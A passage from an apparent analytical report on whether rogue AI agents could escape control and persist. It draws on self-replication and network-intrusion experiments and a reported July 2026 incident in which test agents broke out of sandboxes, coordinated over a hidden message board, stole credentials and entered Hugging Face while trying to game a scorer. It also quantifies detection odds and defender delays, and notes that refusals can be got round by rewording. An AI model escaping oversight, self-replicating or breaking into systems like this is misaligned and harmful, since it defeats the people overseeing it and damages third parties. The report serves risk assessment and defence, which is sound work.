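A constant risk doesn't fit the shorter tasks well either. It would put the 80% horizon at a little over five hours, not 3 hours 6 minutes. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant risk predicts about three times. Other analysts have therefore fitted curves in which the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes a range of curve shapes for the best models. It also quotes Ord, who changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that the failure rates of AI agents "systematically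 decline as the task goes on".

| Curve | Success on a task of 168 human hours |
|---|---|
| Half-life model drawn through the 80% point | 0.0006% |
| Half-life model drawn through the 50% point | 0.07% |
| Risk falls slowly during the task | 0.3% |
| Risk falls quickly during the task | 6% |
| Logistic curve through both points | 12% |

Zhao argues that horizon data can't show whether the risk of failure really falls as a task goes on. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 64 hours on the half of tasks that suit it and four hours on the rest, with constant risk within every task. On average, it succeeds on 45% of 16-hour tasks and 8% of 168-hour tasks. A single half-life fitted to the 16-hour figure would predict only 0.02% at 168 hours. The overall curve flattens only because nearly all the long successes come from the tasks that suit the agent. A rogue agent's prospects would then depend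 mostly on whether escape is a task that suits it.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of METR's sets of runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. This suggests that tasks of similar length differ greatly in how well they suit a model. In Zhao's own analysis, no model showed clear evidence that the risk of failure falls during a task. For five frontier models in METR's older data, the results favoured a rising risk over a constant or falling one. But this result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in the newer data the answer changes with how METR obtained the human completion times.

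### Long execution and error correction

A rising risk would fit what Sinha and colleagues observed in controlled tests. They gave models the plan and all the knowledge a long task required, so only the execution could go wrong. Models became more likely to make mistakes when the text they were working from included their own earlier mistakes. Larger models still had this problem, but letting a model reason before it answered reduced it and allowed the model to carry out much longer tasks.

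*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that language models, with error correction, completed a task of more than a million steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Without error correction, a system that makes an error in 1% of its steps would be expected to fail after about 100 of them.

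Researchers split a long task into the smallest possible parts, had several agents solve each part independently, and let them vote. If each agent is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of three would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, or about 300 times in a million steps. A majority of seven would be wrong about once in three million votes, giving a 71% chance of completing a million steps without an error.

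Voting fails when the agents make the same mistake. If they all misread one position in a thousand, the system will fail after about 1,000 steps on average, no matter how many vote. The researchers therefore flagged suspect answers to reduce shared errors. They also found that the approach was infeasible unless they split the task this finely.

A rogue agent could use the method for parts of its work, such as checking a long series of commands before running them, though it would pay several times as much for inference. But the Towers of Hanoi has a fixed rule for the correct next move, and the puzzle changes only when the player moves a disk. An agent choosing a hosting company has no such rule, and seven copies of one model may all choose the same bad company.

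Agents can also correct their work without voting. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten of those mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting mistake, so it can complete tasks about ten times longer. METR's original paper compared transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than a version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. The newer models still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback.

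An agent in hiding gets uneven feedback on its actions. It learns immediately that a program has crashed, but it may never learn that an analyst has started investigating it. It also can't always undo a mistake it notices, such as sending stolen credentials to someone who reports them.

### Many tries and one success

An agent that can copy itself doesn't need every copy to succeed. At the half-life model's 0.07% success rate, 1,000 independent tries would give about a 50% chance of at least one success. At the logistic curve's 12% rate, six tries would be enough to give at least a 50% chance.

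This depends heavily on the attempts being independent. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More copies would help with the mixed group but probably not with the tasks it always failed. In the extreme case, a 12% success rate could mean that the agent always completes 12% of long tasks and never completes the other 88%, so further attempts would not help.

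Copies would be less likely to fail in the same way if they used different models, hosts and methods of payment, and a copy could learn from the others' failures. But in the server example above, running 1,000 copies for two days would fill 25 servers and cost about $52,000, unless many failed early.

Running many copies would also make an agent easier to detect. If each try has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on, 1,000 independent tries have about one chance in 23,000 of avoiding every such alarm. If the chance per try is 0.1%, the chance of avoiding them all is about 37%. An early alarm wouldn't necessarily stop the other copies, but investigators could learn from it what to look for. Having many copies therefore helps an agent most against defenders who ignore alarms or can't connect one failed attempt with the next.

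An agent may also need less precision to survive than to pass a benchmark. One of METR's tasks requires a finished result that meets the criteria, while survival requires only one working copy at any given time. METR makes the related point that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is not a 1,000-hour task. Paying a host, renewing an account and restarting a crashed program are short jobs that an agent can often repeat.

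Suppose an agent has one such job a day, which would take a person an hour. The logistic curve for Mythos Preview gives it about a 9% chance of failing each time. If the agent lost its server after one failure, it would last 11 days on average. If it lost the server only after three failures in a row, and the failures were independent, it would last more than four years. The true figure would be lower, because an agent that misunderstands its host's payment page on Monday will probably misunderstand it on Tuesday too. Still, the number of consecutive failures an agent can survive affects how long it lasts far more than a modest change in accuracy does. The agents that compromised Hugging Face in July 2026 did so even though many of their actions failed.

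Getting established is harder to divide into short, repeatable jobs. To break out of a guarded network, obtain money and set up somewhere new, an agent must succeed at each stage before starting the next, and its first serious mistake may alert the people guarding the network. The argument from accumulating errors therefore applies more strongly to an agent escaping a closely monitored developer than to one that already has several ordinary servers.

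### How long the limit will last

METR found in its original paper that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. Its January 2026 update gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, between the two shorter figures. The table applies each of the update's three rates to Mythos Preview's horizons, counting from May 2026.

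| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches 168 hours | 80% horizon reaches 168 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | March 2027 | October 2027 |
| 131 days | July 2027 | June 2028 |
| 196 days | March 2028 | June 2029 |

The dates in the 50% column could be too late, because 16 hours is only a lower bound for Mythos Preview.

The fastest rate is the least certain. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, so some of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. Lee adds that the data at the top of the range are too noisy to show whether the jump in early 2026 was real. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined the uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them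 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 131 days, an error of that size would move the table's dates by about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

Growth could also speed up. METR (2026) says there is a good argument that a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon, so growth would eventually become faster than exponential, though there is little data on how much faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

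Naam expects the limit to last much longer outside benchmarks. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Even if that horizon doubled every 131 days, it would take more than three years to grow from 16 minutes to 168 hours.

However, a rogue agent may need to complete far less than 168 hours of skilled work to outlast its responders. If a skilled person would need eight hours to rent a second server under another name and copy the agent there, the half-life model gives Mythos Preview a 71% chance of success and the logistic curve gives 64%. Those estimates lie within the range that METR has measured, although its tasks had no opponents and seldom penalized mistakes. Over a job that long, accumulated errors would stop some agents, but responders couldn't count on errors to stop any particular agent.

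## Experiments on self-copying and network intrusion

In addition to the evidence from time horizons, researchers have directly tested whether agents can self-replicate, which here means setting up a working copy of their weights and harness on another machine. The tests differ mainly in how much of the work the experimenters do for the agent. The easiest give it access to the second machine, while the hardest so far require it to break in.

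### Copying to a machine the agent can already reach

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) told 32 AI systems to replicate themselves but didn't tell them how. Each system had a command line and a simple harness. It had to log in to a target device, transfer its code and weights, install any missing software, and start the model and then the harness. A trial counted as a success only if the copy ran separately from the original and answered queries. The researchers mainly chose open-weight models, because a copy of an agent built on a closed model would still depend on the developer's servers.

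Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded in copying themselves, including one with 14 billion parameters that could run on a personal computer. Over ten trials per system, the success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The largest models' successful copies took at most two hours, the time limit for each of their trials. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, reported replication by two models, in runs that sometimes took more than 30 steps.

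OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models at around the same time and found that the models could do only a few of the sub-tasks that replication requires. Those models ranked well above Pan and colleagues' on public leaderboards, so the difference in results probably came from the harness or the choice of tasks. Pan and colleagues' harness made the model plan three steps ahead and state what it still lacked before each action.

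The original and the copy ran in separate software containers on one physical server, so the weights never crossed the internet. Some agents shut down other programs that got in their way or scanned the system for anything useful, which could attract attention on a monitored machine.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built RepliBench to test the parts of replication separately. The benchmark covers four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a protected system, deploying them on new hardware, and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries.

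If tries are independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten means a 6.7% chance per try. Suppose an escape requires completing four tasks of this difficulty in a row. An agent with ten tries at each task would complete all four in about one in 16 escape attempts, compared with about one in 50,000 for an agent with one try at each. Which figure is more realistic depends on whether a failed try hurts the agent's chances, and outside a laboratory it may alert somebody.

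Air and colleagues cite AISI's finding that success in its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI saw no agent attempt replication spontaneously. The 60% is a score on separate tasks, so it isn't the chance of completing them one after another. AISI cautioned that its later hacking tests didn't show how the models would perform against defended company systems.

### Copying under threat of shutdown

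Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested what agents do when their service is about to disappear. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) both describe the experiment. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that companies use to run many copies of a program across a group of computers. Its instructions told it to keep the service available but did not mention replication. An automated process kept shutting down copies of the service, including any the agent added to the original group. To keep the service available, the agent had to create a separate group that the process didn't touch.

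The researchers tested 21 models and settings, ten times each. Eighteen started a new copy in at least one trial, but only seven ever escaped to a separate group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in 70% of trials, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Qwen2.5-72B started copies in 80% of trials but never escaped. In one run it raised the number of copies to nine, checked the number as it fell, and raised it to nine again. In one of its failed trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a working group but took the continuing shutdowns in the old group as a sign that it had failed, and created another.

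These failures support the view that rogue agents would be noisy. A burst of excess copies uses up computing power without helping the agent survive. But the tendency varied greatly with the model and the task. In a second test, the agents only had to keep a busy service responsive. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both started copies in every trial, but Qwen always started more than the job required and Sonnet 4 never did. When shutdown threatened its service, Sonnet 4 started too many in 90% of trials.

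In a variant of the second test, telling OpenAI's o4-mini not to use cluster resources reduced its replication rate from 90% to 20%. The rate rose to 30% when the researchers added that failure would lead to its shutdown. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that pressure to survive can override a restriction, but the increase is only one more replication in ten trials.

The experiment provides less evidence about escaping from a company's control. The agents had permission to start copies on the cluster, as an operator's own automation often does. Zhang and colleagues accessed the closed models over the internet, so a new copy of one of those agents was another program calling the same model, and no weights moved. The first edition of the laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), placed most models in the green zone for self-replication, meaning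 that routine deployment was acceptable. It placed some reasoning models in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards, and none in the red zone.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran what they believe is the first test in which an agent had to break into a machine and then copy itself there. They put the agent in one container on a GPU server and a deliberately vulnerable web application in another. A single prompt named the target and told the agent to break in, find login details and set up a copy. The agent then worked without human help. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered requests on the target.

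The open-weight models came from Alibaba's Qwen family and copied their own weights, about 119 gigabytes for the largest. In those runs, the first agent broke in and then started a second agent to do the copying, so that neither ran out of space in its context window. Claude and GPT agents cannot reach their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B instead. That model ran on two H100 chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needed a single A100, an older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

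| Model | Took control of the target | Set up a working copy | Working copy, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% | 72% |

The first two columns of results leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time, but rewording the task as an exercise or a safety test could get around refusals. People can also train refusals out of an open-weight model.

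Breaking in was seldom the main obstacle. Opus 4 took control of the target in every run but set up a working copy in only two of 36. When a run failed during copying, the agent had usually run out of room for text or the transfer had timed out. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) had also found that difficulty retaining context was among the main obstacles to lasting replication. Both problems look fixable, and newer models did much better. The success rate rose from 6% with Opus 4 (released in May 2025) to 81% with Opus 4.6 (February 2026). For OpenAI's models, it rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

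To test whether the copies could replicate too, the researchers saved the state of a target after a successful replication and used it to attack a new target. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate was 19% at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The targets had different flaws each time, so the decline doesn't show that copies get worse. The third-hop figure is also imprecise, because 6 successes in 94 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 13%.

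In one test, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It started on the first, broke into the second, copied itself there and launched the copy, which then attacked the next machine. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy was working and could have continued. If each hop had the model's first-hop success rate of 33%, only about one chain in 27 would get that far, so this is the time for a successful chain rather than a typical one.

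Several conditions favoured the agent:

- Each target had one flaw that was easy to exploit, and its application held login details that real applications rarely expose.
- Every target had suitable GPUs and enough disk space, although few servers on the internet have them.
- The prompt told the agent which machine to attack, so it never had to search for one.
- The targets had none of the usual defensive software, and nobody was watching for intruders.

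These agents were told to replicate, but a rogue agent would also need its own reason to do so. Air and colleagues mention an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate was 0.5% without that training.

### How many attempts a copy needs

A population of copies grows only if each copy leaves more than one successor on average before somebody shuts it down. If a copy makes a attempts in its lifetime and each succeeds with probability p, then

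expected new copies = a × p,

and the population grows when a × p is greater than 1. At the third-hop rate of 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts just to replace itself. The table turns this into time, first supposing that a copy makes an attempt every hour and then that it makes one a day.

| Success per attempt | Attempts needed to replace itself | Time at one attempt an hour | Time at one attempt a day |
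|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (Qwen3.5-122B, third hop) | 17 | 17 hours | 17 days |
| 9% (Qwen3.5-122B, second hop) | 11 | 11 hours | 11 days |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B, first hop) | 5 | 5 hours | 5 days |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B, first hop) | 3 | 3 hours | 3 days |
| 81% (Opus 4.6 copying Qwen) | 1.2 | 1 hour 14 minutes | 30 hours |

If responders remove copies sooner than this on average, the population shrinks. In the last row, Opus 4.6 left behind a copy of Qwen, so its successor would replicate at Qwen's rate. A population could sustain the 81% rate only if a model as capable as Opus 4.6 had access to its own weights.

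Results also vary a good deal around the average by chance. A copy that makes 17 attempts, each with a 6% chance of success, has a 35% chance of leaving no successor. If every copy made 34 attempts, the average copy would leave two successors, but a population that started from one copy would still die out about 18% of the time. An agent that starts from several machines is much less likely to die out by chance.

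Each attempt can also expose the copy. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and a chance d of being noticed by somebody who removes the copy at once. A copy then makes 1/d attempts on average and leaves p/d successors, so the population grows only if an attempt is more likely to succeed than to be noticed. To stop that growth, defenders would need to catch just over 6% of attempts by agents that succeed 6% of the time, but more than 81% of attempts by a model that succeeds 81% of the time.

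This result depends on defenders removing the copy immediately. If they take 24 hours to trace and stop it, and it keeps trying every hour, it makes 24 more attempts after the one that exposed it. At a 6% success rate, those attempts alone produce an average of 1.4 new copies, so the population would grow even if defenders noticed every copy's first attempt. Blocking the copy's network connection as soon as an alarm sounds can therefore matter more than improving the alarm.

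The calculation treats attempts as independent and targets as unlimited, but copies tend to fail in the same ways, as they do on long tasks, and suitable targets run out as the population grows. Defenders who find one copy can also warn the owners of similar machines, which lowers the success rate for every other copy.

### Simulated company networks

Palisade's agents attacked one isolated machine at a time. AISI tests intrusion on whole simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, but the agents in those tests don't copy themselves. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

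Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026. In testing that AISI reported in May, it completed 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 completed 3, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview also became the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, completing it in 3 of 10 runs. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones, and the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed models by about seven months.

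None of these scores measures whether defenders would have noticed the agent. The Decoder reports that the ranges leave out active defenders. An agent could therefore make any amount of noise without anyone responding to an alert. AISI itself called The Last Ones a "small, weakly defended network", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

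AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but in December it announced that two had. The range simulates a company with sensitive research, separate networks for different departments, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI did not plant a route through it. GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the research network in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

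Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy ran automated endpoint protection, software that blocks or flags suspicious activity on each machine. But there was no security team and no human or AI incident response, so again nobody acted on a warning. A deputy head of technology at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

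The times still give a rough idea of what such a team would have faced:

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The Engadget article *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Defenders who cut off the intruder within five hours of the start would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra in every run. Defenders who took a day would have been too late in at least half of its runs, but would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than four hours' rent on the eight-GPU server in the earlier cost example, so expense is unlikely to have stopped it before the defenders did.

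Real intrusions could take more or less time than this. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up let them reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI called this an unintended position of "assumed compromise", as quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. But it may have been more secure than many real companies' networks, and AISI thinks that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. An agent that tried to avoid detection might work more slowly, but these runs don't show how much.

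AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between Zero Energy's networks and to start models both inside and outside them. These changes would make intrusion harder, but the range still wouldn't measure detection unless it also had someone to respond.

### Tests that include evasion or defenders

FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the AI security company Irregular, tests models on real phones, hosted services, databases and live networks with their ordinary defences in place. *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how it measures partial success. Irregular hides distinctive files, database entries and apps in the target system, and if one appears in the model's reasoning, the graders know the model got past a barrier. Defenders use similar decoys as alarms, but in this benchmark a model that finds one earns credit and can continue the attack.

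Irregular also tests evasion separately in shorter challenges. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model's results improved on intrusion but hardly changed on evasion.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Astra was therefore much better at breaking into networks, but its measured ability to hide was almost the same. This is some of the best experimental evidence that rogue agents will be conspicuous, although it covers only two models from one developer. It also does not show how the 52% would translate into hours before detection on a real network. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but it judged that the model could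 pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

Other experimenters have set AI agents that imitated five known hacking groups against AI defenders with standard monitoring software. In all ten runs on a simulated company network, the attackers compromised between 2 and 12 machines, so having a defender didn't guarantee that the attack would fail. Experimenters could eventually use such contests to measure response time directly, by recording when a defender first noticed the attacker and when it cut off the attacker's last machine.

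### From laboratory speed to spread on the internet

Palisade's four-machine chain is good evidence about copying speed. The machines belonged to different cloud companies and the weights crossed real networks, so distance doesn't make replication slow for a model of that size, though larger models take longer to move. Air and colleagues didn't tune the harness or prompts for individual models, so a determined operator could probably raise the success rates.

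The experiments provide less evidence about how long an agent would take to find its next target. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle to replication on the internet, but they didn't test it. The search could also be the noisiest part, since an agent may have to probe a great many machines to find one it can use.

Air and colleagues accept that defenders could in principle notice large transfers, unusual GPU use, new model servers and network scanning. They expect detection to be difficult in practice, because companies that work with AI routinely move large models and the agents varied their methods from run to run. They add that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. But that median covers all kinds of intrusion. A company whose expensive GPUs start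 serving an unfamiliar model might notice much sooner, particularly if its own work slows down, while the owner of an idle server might take longer.

Even if the ten-day figure is right, the number of successors depends on how quickly a copy finds suitable targets. If it finds one every hour, it makes 240 attempts in ten days and, at a 6% success rate, leaves about 14 successors. If it finds one a day, it makes ten attempts and leaves 0.6 on average, so the population dies out even if nobody responds any faster. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, the same ten attempts would leave about three successors.

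## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Most of the intrusion tests had no defenders who could respond to an alarm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which did have such defenders. The two companies later published enough detail to work out how quickly they responded.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program. The agent proves success by submitting a "flag", a piece of data it is supposed to obtain only by breaking in. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, but could download software from an internal package server. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The research model drove most of the attack.

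Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. The package server was one of the few things they could reach, and they used it to exchange messages and get onto the internet.

### The warnings before the attack

| Date (2026) | Event |
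|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the package server asking others for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the server. A port sweep (a search for open network services) sets off an alert, but on-call staff let the run continue. |
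| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic makes the server unavailable. Staff find the compromise and rebuild the server. |
| 7–8 July | The cyber evaluations resume. Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
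| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | The two companies work out that they are investigating the same incident. |
| 23 July | By this date, staff report that they have shut down the research model's whole family. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and stops one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from that family. |

An alert on 27 June came about a day after the agents gained administrator rights. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board and a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Halting the evaluations that day would have stopped them two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face.

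The outage a week later forced a larger response. Staff discovered an unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline, withdrew a shared credential and blocked the flaw that the agents had used. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July, at most about a day after the evaluations resumed.

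The missed warnings also meant that, by July, the research model had in effect practised on weaknesses that OpenAI had failed to close. OpenAI had trained it while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more often as training went on, and had sometimes earned a reward for it.

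### How long each company took

One of Hugging Face's production machines first returned confidential data to an agent at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the company said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July. The last recovered action came at 14:14 that Monday, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face therefore detected the intrusion between 43 and 58 hours after the first return of confidential data, and took at most 14 more hours to stop it. Detection was much faster than the ten-day median that Air and colleagues cited.

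However, Hugging Face had only shut the agents out. It didn't know who was running them and couldn't switch them off. OpenAI kept running ExploitGym agents for six more days, and on 19 July some of them broke further into OpenAI's own systems. Only that activity set off the alert that started OpenAI's main response.

The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, eleven and a half days after agents regained internet access. Responders connected it with ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, but they did not yet know of any link to Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI contacted the company again, this time about stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced some of them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison,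 2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same.

| Response | Noticing | Tracing, after noticing | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 43 to 58 hours | About 7 days to identify OpenAI | At most 14 hours after noticing |
| OpenAI, from 26 June | About a day | Soon after the alert | 8 days after the alert, and only partly |
| OpenAI, from 8 July | 11.5 days | 5.5 hours to the evaluation, about a day to Hugging Face | About 4 days for most of the model family, 10 for the last checkpoint |

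The intervals can't simply be added together, because Hugging Face stopped the agents before tracing them, and OpenAI was still tracing them after it had begun to stop them. The response took three weeks from the renewed internet access on 8 July to the last shutdown on 29 July, or nine weeks counting from the first internet access in May.

Some of the dates are uncertain. OpenAI says that staff had reported the model family shut down by 23 July, but also that the company stopped all training and inference for the research model on 25 July. The two companies' reconstructions also differ. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* follows Hugging Face and puts the agents' first command with full control of an outside computer at 04:01 on 9 July, whereas OpenAI first confirms such control at 11:34.

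The attack was already fading when the defenders cut it off, so Hugging Face may also deserve less credit for ending it than its response time suggests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. The number of recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 the next day and 1,130 on 13 July.

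### Noise

The agents were as noisy as the argument predicts. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of these actions failed and "went nowhere". On the busiest day, the agents averaged more than five recorded actions a minute.

Hugging Face's security software detected some of this activity. SANS describes the early probes as weak signals, each below the threshold for escalation. According to noze, nobody put the signals together during the attack, but Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, and Cato Networks (2026) write that the software combined them into a coherent warning and gave it too low a priority. Hatagale adds that the system never paged the on-call team. The attack also took place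 mostly on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI has made a similar change and now uses AI models to monitor agents' actions in training and testing, along with the reasoning they write out as they work (their chains of thought). If the people on call can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a page, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have cut the time to notice from eleven and a half days to at most a little over two, although this is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight.

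Failed actions could help defenders recognise this kind of attacker. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists repeated actions, many parallel actions and misleading log entries among the signs of an AI-driven attack. But the volume of actions makes the important ones harder to find. By Hatagale's count, only 56 of the recorded actions, about 0.3%, moved data out of Hugging Face.

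### Errors in a group of agents

According to METR's investigation, by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, the attack continued despite so many failures because hundreds of agents took part and could communicate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

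These agents learned from one another, whereas the calculation for many tries in the section on long tasks assumed that each attempt was independent. When one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, it posted them for the rest. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances in the test but would give the others information. One acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. When a run ended, its discoveries remained available to the agents still working.

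A group like this can tolerate a high error rate because only one agent has to find each step, and the others can then copy it. Accumulating errors therefore limit hundreds of communicating agents much less than they limit one agent working alone.

The agents all made the same mistake despite communicating with each other. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce a valid flag for any of their tasks. But they assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the method they already had.

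METR concludes the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face believes they wanted the test solutions, and they did access five datasets connected with such solutions. If METR is right, about 700 agents broke into another company to get around an obstacle that did not exist, and their mistake greatly widened the damage rather than making them fail early.

### Speed

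The agents were fairly slow to find a way into Hugging Face. They first obtained confidential data from a production machine a little over three days after regaining internet access. Hugging Face recovered only 1,135 actions from 10 July, which noze describes as a day of low-volume reconnaissance.

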